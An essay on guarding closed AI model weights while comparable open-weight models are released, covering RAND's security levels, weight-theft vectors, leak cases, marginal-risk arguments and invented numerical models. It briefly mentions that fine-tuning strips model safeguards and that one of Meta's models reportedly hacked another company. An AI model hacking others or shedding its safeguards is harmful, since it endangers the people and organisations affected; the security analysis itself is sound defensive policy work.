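# Guarding Closed AI Model Weights While Comparable Models Are Released Openly

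## Model weights, open releases and the effort to guard closed ones

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer's computers run the model over vast amounts of text and other data and adjust these numbers, often many billions of them, until the model performs well. Everything the model learns, from French grammar to finding flaws in software, comes from these adjustments. Some developers of frontier models (models that match or exceed the most capable ones existing at the time) keep their weights secret and treat their theft as a threat to national security. Other developers publish the weights of models that are only some months behind. Both practices have grown since 2023, and it is not obvious that guarding some weights makes sense while others are published.

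### Why a copied file is enough

Weights are attractive to thieves because a model costs so much more to make than to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, compares the two costs. Making the weights takes huge amounts of computing power, data and technical skill, and training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the finished model takes computing power and knowledge of its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights file.

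The file can still be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each they fill about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4, as an article in the Chinese technology press pointed out (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). A home computer almost certainly can't run it. Anyone who owns or can rent data-centre servers can, including a great many companies, universities, criminal groups and governments.

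### Open-weight and closed-weight models

An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. The term is narrower than "open source". Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service, or not at all. OpenAI told VentureBeat that outsiders reach its most capable models through an online interface and that the weights stay under its control (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*).

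That control helps a developer preserve a model's safeguards. If the developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a pathogen, users can get around the refusals only through clever prompting as long as the developer alone holds the weights. Anyone else who obtains the weights can remove the refusals by further training, known as fine-tuning, which Özcan and colleagues describe as cheap and easy. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

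Releasing a model's weights also prevents its developer from monitoring how it is used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for suspicious requests and close the accounts behind them, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy on their own machines. Licence terms do little to make up for this. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese researchers allegedly put to military use although the licence forbade it.

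A developer cannot take back model weights after releasing them openly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, describes this as a defining feature of open-weight models, along with the ease of removing their safeguards. Because the last chance to take precautions is before release, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case testing at that stage, including deliberately retraining the model to be harmful.

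The same freedoms make open-weight models useful. Researchers can study them, companies can adapt them, and users don't have to send private data to the developer. A thief who copies a closed model gets these freedoms too. But theft gives the model to one party, which has strong reasons to keep the theft secret, while a release gives it to everyone at once, including defenders.

### RAND's security levels

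The current agenda for guarding weights goes back to a RAND report published in May 2024, after an interim version in 2023. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The concern was mostly about future models. Sella Nevo, who led the research, told VentureBeat that it seemed plausible that models would be significant for national security within two years.

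RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining a model's weights, in nine categories. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. With a $180 USB cable, an attacker can gain full remote control of a device. Other vectors are well beyond what most companies plan for, such as bribery, getting an agent hired, reading stray signals from hardware, armed break-ins and military takeover. The list also includes distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers and requires no access to the weights.

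The experts then estimated how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. From these estimates RAND built five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class. Broadly, if a class of attacker could feasibly use a vector, the measures against that vector belong in that class's level. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting the know-how behind AI training, reprints the definitions with the size of operation that each level should withstand.

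| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the attack | Examples of measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Interfaces that hinder copying, insider-threat programme |
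| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, mostly states | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage with no outside connection, eight independent layers of security |

On this scale, RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. Insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but much better access. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

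Weights are easy to guard in only one respect, their size, and the SL4 limit on outgoing data takes advantage of it. The same limit would not protect a trade secret short enough to fit on a sheet of paper. Through a connection capped at one megabyte a second, a 5.6-terabyte file would take about 65 days to transfer out. Compressing it to 1.4 terabytes would cut that to 16 days, which is still a long time for a theft to go unnoticed.

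States are the hardest attackers to stop. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. It estimated that the defences that might do so could take around five years to develop and deploy, and would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The evidence is poor and will remain so for some time, because states rarely reveal such operations and victims may take years to discover them. SL5 is therefore best read as an informed estimate of what stopping them would require.

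Work on the upper levels has continued. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sketches purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strict internal partitions and links that carry data in only one direction. These facilities would have limited connectivity and software that operators cannot freely change, which would be difficult for a company whose business is answering millions of requests over the internet.

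This advice is for developers who want to keep their weights private. RAND sets aside models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure, and observes that there is no point in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has made it public. RAND leaves others to decide whether a given model should be secured, and lists "whether comparable capabilities are already available through other means" among the factors they should weigh. That was one factor among several in 2024, but the open releases of the following two years made it much harder to ignore.

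### Open releases from Llama to Kimi

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers had to apply for access, which the company would grant case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use, so the models were not open in the present sense. The weights leaked online less than two weeks later.

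By July 2024 Meta had dropped the application form. It released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, for general download, along with a letter by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defending openness. Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) presented the model as the first "frontier-level" open one, trained on more than 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Scores on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI support this claim. Llama 3.1 405B scores 128, level with OpenAI's best model of May 2024 and two points below Anthropic's best model of June 2024. It ranked second of 67 models at its release and now ranks 169th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*.

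The Chinese company DeepSeek followed on 20 January 2025 with R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's o1, a closed model of the same type, and released it under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1 and invited others to distil their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts R1 and the Qwen models of Alibaba, another Chinese company, among the releases that narrowed the gap with closed models after January 2025. In the same period, OpenAI released open weights for the first time since 2019.

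Chinese developers have supplied the strongest open-weight models in 2026. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, promising to release the weights, and posted them in early November on Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Huawei announced that its AI chips would run the model, so users would not need American hardware.

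K3.1 Pro comes closer to the best closed models on some tests than on others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Agent Arena, which ranks models using more than 17,500 real working sessions, 问舟 reports that it came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. Both results are compatible with a lag of some months on broad measures.

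### The puzzle

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model today, and another developer will openly release an equally capable one in a few months. A thief who copies the closed model gains only those months of early access. Even then, his advantage is only the difference between the stolen model and the best one he could already download or build. To stop him, the developer may have to spend heavily, slow its own researchers and rebuild its data centres. Why should it guard its weights if a comparable model will soon be free?

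RAND thought that the strongest defences might take five years to build, and Llama 3.1 405B fell from second place to 169th in less than half that time. Almost any model worth stealing today will be ordinary before those defences are ready. They may still be worth building, since they would protect whatever model the developer has by then, and a developer that keeps its lead will always have a newer one to protect. Their value depends on how long that lead is and what a thief could do with it.

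People arguing about this subject often conflate three separate questions. The first is whether a developer can protect its weights, which is an engineering question. RAND's answer in 2024 was yes against most attackers and no against the most determined states. The second is whether the protection is worth its cost, which depends on the particular model, the length of the lead and the other routes by which capability spreads. Even perfect protection might not be worth the money. The third is whether other developers should publish their weights. Those companies, often in a different country, make that decision, and the developer guarding its own weights has to take the outcome more or less as given. Someone can therefore welcome open releases and still want a closed developer to protect its weights, or think an open release reckless and still conclude that, now it has happened, guarding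 a similar closed model is a waste of money.

There are four views on guarding closed weights while comparable models are released openly. Some people think secrecy is futile, because weights leak and competitors catch up whatever a developer does. Others think security is worth only as much as the lead it protects. A third group argues that the strongest models, which developers use internally and have not released, are a different kind of asset, so comparing free models with those on public sale leaves out the models that most need guarding. A fourth group concludes that if a model is dangerous enough to guard, open releases of equally dangerous models need limits too. Whether to limit such releases is disputed in the United States in 2026.

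## The view that keeping weights secret is futile

The best-known argument against secrecy appeared in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Mark Zuckerberg's letter defending open models addressed a common worry in Washington that open releases give China powerful models. He argued that China would get the models anyway. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), have argued similarly. Meta releases open-weight models and a16z has invested in developers that do, including Mistral of France, so both companies have a stake in this view, as closed developers do in the opposite one.

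### Zuckerberg's argument from espionage

Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* (2024) reprints the main passage of Zuckerberg's argument. He wrote that America's adversaries excel at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies do far too little to make it harder. He reasoned that if American developers all kept their models closed, a few big companies and the country's adversaries would probably have the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out. He added that closed development made it more likely that the United States would not lead at all. TIME quoted him as saying that closing models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies".

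The argument is strong if China gets the models either way, because closing them then shuts out only people who don't steal them. But this assumes that theft is both nearly certain and quick. If China had an even chance of stealing each model, or usually needed a year to do it, closing would keep many models out of its hands while they were still new, and that gain would have to be weighed against the startups' loss. That loss is also smaller than the letter suggests, because startups can usually pay to use a closed model through its developer's service, though they cannot modify it or run it privately.

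Zuckerberg thought the United States could still keep its lead. He wanted the leading companies to work closely with the government and its allies to make the best use of new advances, which he thought would give them a lasting first-mover advantage. On this view, a country stays ahead by building and adopting new models faster than its rivals, and it matters less who has a copy of the previous one.

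Stealing a model's weights on a thumb drive is more or less realistic. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, and shops were already selling one-terabyte sticks in 2024. Models have grown since, and the 5.6-terabyte Kimi K3.1 Pro would need a larger portable drive. A thief can compress the file, though, and may not need a data centre to use it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model with 816 billion weights that runs on high-end Apple desktop computers.

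Weights that fit on a thumb drive are not necessarily easy to steal, because the harder step is getting them from a guarded server onto the drive. A developer can keep the weights off laptops, block the ports on its servers and cap the rate at which data leaves its network. At a cap of one megabyte a second, copying even Llama 3.1 would take more than nine days.

### Andreessen's and Horowitz's versions

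Andreessen made a more general case against secrecy in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (January 2024). When the host, the economist Tyler Cowen, asked why open-source AI mattered for national security, Andreessen criticised "security through obscurity", the practice of hiding a program's source code so that attackers can't find its flaws. He said the flaws are still there and the code is easy to steal, because a thief can get the cleaning staff to put a USB stick into a machine at three in the morning. He thought it safer to publish the code, let many people look for mistakes, and design the program to stay secure even when attackers have read it.

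The argument that security should not depend on secrecy is respectable for source code but fits model weights badly. Cryptographers have defended a version of it since the nineteenth century, holding that a cipher should be safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A bank hides its code to protect the accounts behind it, and publishing the code might protect those accounts better. A model's weights are themselves the thing worth stealing, so publishing them can't protect them. Publishing weights also helps only partly with fixing flaws, because outside researchers can study an open-weight model's weaknesses closely but cannot repair the copies that other people have already downloaded.

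Andreessen made his most quoted remark that March, while quarrelling online with Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI who had defended the company's decision to publish less of its research. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, describes the exchange. Andreessen compared the race for artificial general intelligence with the race for the atomic bomb, likened American AI labs' security to Swiss cheese, and wrote that the obvious conclusion was to nationalise OpenAI immediately. He then clarified that he did not want the government to intervene; he was describing what follows from other people's premises. If AI really resembles the bomb, it makes no sense to leave it with a private company that spies can easily penetrate, and he took this to show that OpenAI's move to closed development was foolish. Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI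 at the time, agreed that a state could easily steal its intellectual property. Hetzner's article gives no evidence from either man about OpenAI's defences.

Someone can accept the comparison with the bomb and still reject nationalisation, because governments can help private companies guard their weights. RAND expected the highest level of protection to need such help. The bomb is also a mixed precedent. Soviet spies penetrated the American project, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American test in July 1945. Even with stolen documents, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals model weights gets the finished product, which makes weights a better target than bomb designs and gives their owner more reason to guard them.

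Horowitz's version dates from April 2026. According to a16z's summary of the episode *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future* (2026), Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that "keeping secrets was always a delusion", though this may not be Horowitz's own wording. The summary also claims that while American policy kept innovation closed, Chinese developers took over open-source AI and gained the power to shape how AI handles subjects such as free speech and the Tiananmen Square massacre.

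Nationality is poor evidence of spying, and the argument also treats research ideas and weights as the same kind of secret. An engineer of any nationality who changes jobs takes with him what he has learned about training models, but he cannot memorise hundreds of billions of numbers. To take the weights, he has to copy a very large file, and his employer can restrict who can do that and watch for attempts. A company might therefore be able to keep its weights secret even if it cannot keep its research ideas secret for long.

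Together these men make three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that nobody can prevent theft, that theft has already happened, and that secrecy does more harm than good.

### Whether anyone can prevent theft

Suppose that a thief has a chance *p* of getting a model's weights under a developer's present security, and a smaller chance *q* after the developer improves it. If the theft would do harm *H* and the improvements cost *C*, they are worth buying when

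(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

Andreessen's Swiss cheese remark is about *p*, which may well be high. To show that security is futile, he would have to show that *q* is almost as high. Holes in a company's present defences are not evidence of that. They may even suggest that *q* is much lower than *p*, since a company that has neglected cheap precautions has more to gain from taking them. Zuckerberg's complaint that companies operate carelessly implies that they could make theft harder by being more careful.

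Security can also be worth paying for when it often fails. If better defences cut the chance of theft from 90% to 60%, the thief still succeeds more often than not, but a third of the expected harm is gone. (These figures are only an illustration; nobody has measured the real ones.)

The numbers also vary by thief, which is why RAND grades security by the attacker it should stop. Zuckerberg wrote only about foreign states, the hardest case. A criminal gang might sell stolen weights to anyone who pays, and a resentful employee might post them online for free. Stopping the gang and the employee is therefore useful even if China succeeds, because one secret copy in Beijing is very different from thousands of public ones. A Slashdot commenter argued that open release gives the whole Chinese software industry a model to build products on, whereas a stolen model is harder to obtain and to turn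 into a product.

It is much less certain that anyone could stop a state that made the theft a priority. In one online discussion of AI security, a proponent of very strong protection defined the aim as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. He thought this roughly matched SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. A critic who had worked in formal security replied that only never creating the model would give even 80% protection for two years against an effort that ranked among the Chinese state's highest priorities. The proponent explained that he meant only the spy agencies' most important operations, but the critic still thought it unreasonable to expect to protect a file in use for that long.

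The critic gave two reasons. He thought that RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques, and that companies would never adopt the measures it did list. He expected network isolation and the controls on suppliers to be enough to put them off. In his experience, organisations that asked for very high assurance tended to refuse what it required, install something much weaker and then treat the two as equivalent. The second objection is too cynical to settle the matter, but isolating the network is difficult for a company that has to serve customers.

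Both estimates are guesses, and two years is longer than most models stay near the frontier. If the risk were spread evenly over time, an 80% chance of keeping the weights secret for two years would mean about a 95% chance of keeping them secret for six months, and a 50% chance would mean about 84%. But this assumption makes the defender's odds look too good, because spies who have spent a year getting into a company's network can stay there and copy the next model on the day it is finished.

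Delay and detection have some value for the same reason. A state that needs eight months to extract a model gets an older model than one that needs a week. A developer that notices the theft can close the route the thieves used before its next model is ready, and can warn the government that a rival has the current one. If it notices nothing, it may keep losing every model it makes. Security should therefore not be judged by whether it makes theft impossible, although the sceptics are probably right that nothing can.

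### Leaks and thefts on record

In the first prominent case, the original Llama weights leaked in March 2023 and spread through a link on the message board 4chan. The leak did not require a break-in, because Meta had given out copies on the condition that recipients not share them, and a recipient shared them anyway.

A Mistral model also leaked in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked the model, which was an older one. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can't prevent a leak but can help a developer recognise its own model and trace the leak.

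The Google case is the clearest example of theft for China's benefit, and it did not involve weights. Between 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to his personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains its models. Ding pasted material into a note-taking application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which helped him to avoid immediate detection. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His method would not work for a weights file of several terabytes.

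Other incidents also do not show that anyone stole weights. An intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 reportedly took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models. In March 2026 Nolan reported in Fortune that Anthropic had mistakenly leaked the source code of its AI coding tool, days after accidentally revealing an upcoming model called Mythos. In July the White House accused a Chinese startup of stealing proprietary AI technology, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026), but so general an accusation does not establish that anyone copied a weights file.

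No developer is publicly known to have lost the weights of a leading closed model to a foreign state. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, since one could stay hidden for years, but it leaves the claim that China already has the weights unsupported. Zuckerberg's argument doesn't depend on that claim, because he was predicting what would happen if American developers closed their models. Horowitz's argument comes closer to depending on it, because if secrecy was always a delusion, the weights should already have leaked.

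The two confirmed leaks of weights do suggest that ordinary precautions deserve attention. Both began with people outside the developer who had received copies legitimately. The developers could have prevented either leak with little effort by giving copies to fewer outsiders, or by letting them use the model without holding the file. Neither measure required the kind of facility that RAND proposes for defence against the most capable states.

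### What secrecy costs

Sceptics point to several drawbacks of closed models: outsiders can't study or adapt them, a few companies gain power over everyone else, and the rest of the world builds on Chinese open-weight models instead. These drawbacks are serious, but most of them come from the decision not to release a model and don't depend on how well the developer then guards the weights.

A developer can publish its weights, keep and guard them, or keep them with little security. Zuckerberg argues for publishing. A company that agrees with him about espionage but stays closed for commercial reasons would logically choose the third option to save money. Startups and universities would then face all the disadvantages of a closed model, while criminals, competitors and spies could steal it more easily. Few people defend this approach, though some companies may have taken it.

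Guarding weights has drawbacks, such as slower research, but a developer can limit them by protecting the weights more strictly than everything else. When Andreessen attacked Khosla, Khosla was defending a broader secrecy about research. A company can publish much of its research while keeping its weights on a few guarded machines, and the complaint that secrecy holds back science applies much less to that arrangement.

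The benefits of publishing are also in dispute. Zuckerberg has long held that if everyone has capable AI, defenders with large resources can keep attackers in check. A critic in TIME's report on the 2024 letter replied that defenders against catastrophic dangers have to succeed every time, because one successful attack is enough. A virus can spread and kill within days, while a treatment may take years to deploy. If the critic is right, keeping a dangerous model from most would-be attackers has a large benefit even if one state steals it. If Zuckerberg is right, wider access might make everyone safer. The answer probably depends on the danger, since harm to people can't be repaired in hours the way software can.

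### Meta's course since 2024

Even in 2024 Zuckerberg did not promise to release everything. He said on a podcast that year that open release might become unsafe if AI's capabilities changed significantly, according to Nolan (2025) in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. He also had a commercial reason for openness. Meta did not depend on selling access to its models, so giving Llama away cost it less than a similar release would have cost OpenAI.

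His tone changed in July 2025, when he wrote in a blog post that "superintelligence", AI that surpasses people in every domain, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a closed model it had built over nine months. Quartz (2026) called this a departure from the Llama releases, although Meta said it hoped to open future versions.

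Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta turned back towards openness in August. It released a family of small models called Muse Glimmer and announced that it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. In July it had signed an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. Nolan suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

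Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. He bases his case for openness on the balance of power. He thinks it most dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nobody else could then check those labs or their models. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg: AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control*, that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others discuss.

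He wrote in the essay that competitors copy innovations within months and that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". He was thinking mainly of customers, who want the best model available, and of American leadership over China. But if a two-month lead is that valuable, a theft that erases it does real damage, and a developer has reason to pay to prevent it. He favoured other ways of keeping the lead, such as faster construction of data centres and export controls on chips, and did not repeat his claim that China would steal closed models anyway.

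One of its proposals would even make theft easier if nobody planned for the risk. Zuckerberg wants frontier developers to give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, so that officials can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the model's release. If officials received the files themselves, the government would need to guard them as carefully as the developer does.

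Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta told Chen (2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*) that the model had received extra safety training and met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. By then Meta had a better model, Muse Wonder, which it wanted to keep proprietary. Kitson (2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance.

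By the reasoning of the 2024 letter, keeping Muse Wonder closed would deny it to startups and universities but not to China. Meta may simply want to stop competitors from using its best model for free. Closed weights achieve that even if a spy has a copy, since most companies don't run stolen software. Meta's essay also describes paid versions of its AI, so giving everything away could lose it more revenue now than in the days of Llama. If security is part of the reason, as Wang said, Meta must think it has some chance of keeping the weights from the people it worries about.

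## The view that security is worth only the lead it protects

Meta guards Muse Wonder and gives away Muse Spark Open, and someone could defend that combination without agreeing with Zuckerberg that secrecy fails. A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over the strongest model he could use without stealing, and only until an equally good model is freely available. On this view, a developer should match its security spending to the length of its lead, spending heavily if it is a year ahead and hardly anything if it is three weeks ahead.

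The argument draws on research into the risks of publishing weights and on research into how AI capabilities spread.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open-weight models as how much they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies already allow. An open model that explains a fact about a pathogen adds little risk if that fact is on Wikipedia. To estimate marginal risk, an analyst describes the threat and the people behind it, assesses the danger and the defences that would exist without open models, and looks for evidence of what open models add. The analyst then considers how easily new defences could handle the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six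 incomplete.

In early 2024 the method gave a low marginal risk for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use the new models too. It gave a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and after that even a beginner could produce the pictures far more easily than with Photoshop. The low rating for software flaws may no longer hold, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that two closed models from April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

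In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) adopted the same approach in a report to the president on open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, exceeded the risk from search engines and lesser AI models, and came from future releases "over and above" the weights already available. It included the last condition because restrictions can affect only unreleased models. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for monitoring open models without mandating restrictions on them.

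Both works are about whether to publish weights, but the same reasoning applies to theft if one asks what the stolen file adds to what the thief already has. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explicitly applies it to security. Google may lower the security it recommends for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker protection, because "the marginal benefit of higher security is limited".

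### How capabilities spread

A thief's next-best model keeps improving even if nobody publishes anything. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple relation:

performance = *f*ₜ(money invested in computing power for training)

The function *f*ₜ rises with time *t* because chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Reaching a given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which is called the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A given budget also buys more performance each year, which is called the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore reach a new capability first, companies with moderate budgets follow, and eventually individuals can afford it. By then the biggest spenders have moved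 on to newer capabilities, so their lead can last indefinitely even though each particular capability spreads.

Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a lab's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. They want governments and developers to use this time to prepare. Theft lets the thief skip the wait for the capability, and open release lets everyone skip it.

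*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar argument in terms of money. If developers stopped increasing their spending on training and improved their models mainly by letting them compute for longer on each answer, stealing the weights would save a thief only the cost of training a similar model, which falls about fourfold a year. Stealing a model that cost $100 million to train today would save the thief about $25 million a year from now and $6 million a year after that. The thief would also have to pay to run the model, and running it on the scale of a leading commercial service would cost much more than the training avoided. Training savings are a suitable measure of what the theft is worth to a state or company that could have trained the model itself, but not to a gang that could never have raised $25 million and so gets something it could not have bought.

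### A worked example

A simple model makes the argument easier to test. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model at month 0, and an equally capable open-weight model is released at month *L*. A thief who copies the closed model at month *s* has *L* − *s* months in which it is better than any model he could download. For example, if the developer uses its model internally for two months before releasing it to the public, and the open model is released four months after that, then *L* is 6, and a theft at month 1 gives the thief a five-month advantage. Comparing only the two release dates would give four months, which underestimates the thief's advantage.

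As before, let *p* be the chance of theft under present security and *q* the chance after improvements. The improvements save, on average,

(*p* − *q*) × (*L* − *s*) months of a thief's advantage.

Cutting the chance of theft from 60% to 20% reduces the expected advantage from three months to one, which saves two months. Now suppose the open equal arrives only one month after the public launch. *L* falls to 3, the same theft gives two months of advantage, and the same improvements save only 0.8 months. Their cost has not changed, but their benefit has fallen by 60%. If each month of advantage does harm *h*, the earlier test, that improvements should prevent more harm than their cost *C*, becomes

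(*p* − *q*) × (*L* − *s*) × *h* > *C*.

Even if open developers catch up on the day of the public launch, *L* is 2 and the improvements still save 0.4 months, because the thief could have had the model while only its developer was using it. Developers worried about theft should therefore have their defences ready when training ends, well before the launch.

Delaying a theft can be almost as good as preventing it. Suppose a comparable open model will be released in month 6, and better security leaves the chance of theft at 60% but delays it from month 1 to month 4. The thief's expected advantage falls from 3 months to 1.2. After month 6, this reason for guarding the model disappears, although the developer may still want to keep competitors from selling it.

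### Thieves who stay

The thief in the example takes one model, but a spy who keeps his access to the developer's network can also take later ones. Suppose the developer finishes a model every three months, the spy copies each one a month later, and an equally capable open model arrives six months after the original. Over two years, the spy would have a better model than anyone can download for 23 of the 24 months, compared with five months for the one-time thief.

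If open models match closed ones after three months instead of six, the advantage of a thief who steals once falls from five months to two. The advantage of a spy with standing access falls only from 23 months to 16, because he replaces each stolen model soon after an open one matches it. His access keeps him closer to the frontier, so faster open releases do much less to make his spying pointless.

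A developer that judges how much security it needs by the value of its current model will therefore spend too little on finding intruders. In the example with the longer lag, catching the spy just after his first copy would save 18 of his 23 months, while preventing a one-off theft altogether would save five. The marginal argument may be right that a model needs little protection if an open model will match it next month, but the network from which a thief could take its successors still needs a lot.

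### What different thieves gain

Thieves also differ in which models they could use without stealing. Pilz and colleagues expect frontier developers to have their largest advantage over individuals. They think authoritarian states and irresponsible companies could train models much closer to the frontier. The next table compares three actors, again with invented numbers and a theft at month 1.

| Actor | When it would have an equal model anyway | Advantage from theft | Chance of theft before and after better security | Expected months saved |
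|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group that relies on open models | Month 6 | 5 months | 10%, then 2% | 0.4 |
| State whose own models are three months behind | Month 3 | 2 months | 60%, then 40% | 0.4 |
| Actor able only to download | Month 6 | None | Zero, then zero | 0 |

The state gains less from a theft than the criminals do, but it is much more likely to succeed. With these figures the two differences cancel out, so better security prevents as many months of advantage for the state as for the criminals. Stopping a determined state would probably cost more, since it would take SL5, while SL3 might be enough to stop the criminals. The harm from a month of advantage may differ too, since a state might use a model for years of espionage and a gang might use it for one large fraud.

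Chinese companies have the strongest open-weight models before anyone else can download them. The best model China has without theft is therefore probably better than the best free one, and the lag between closed and public models overstates what China would gain from a single theft. Ongoing access to American developers' weights would still let it keep up if those developers pulled further ahead.

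Google uses a similar comparison for models that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It thinks these models would most help people with few or moderate resources, and that such people are unlikely to threaten its weights as seriously as the crime syndicates and insiders RAND describes. It recommends SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, although it accepts that a leak could be highly damaging. The weak point in this reasoning is that a gang could steal the weights and sell them to a terrorist who would never have been given access by the developer.

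The actor in the last row of the table can't steal anything, so better security makes no direct difference to him. He gets the capability at month 6 unless a thief shares the weights sooner. If an insider posts them online at month 1, everyone who can download and run them gets the capability five months earlier.

### How much harm a month does

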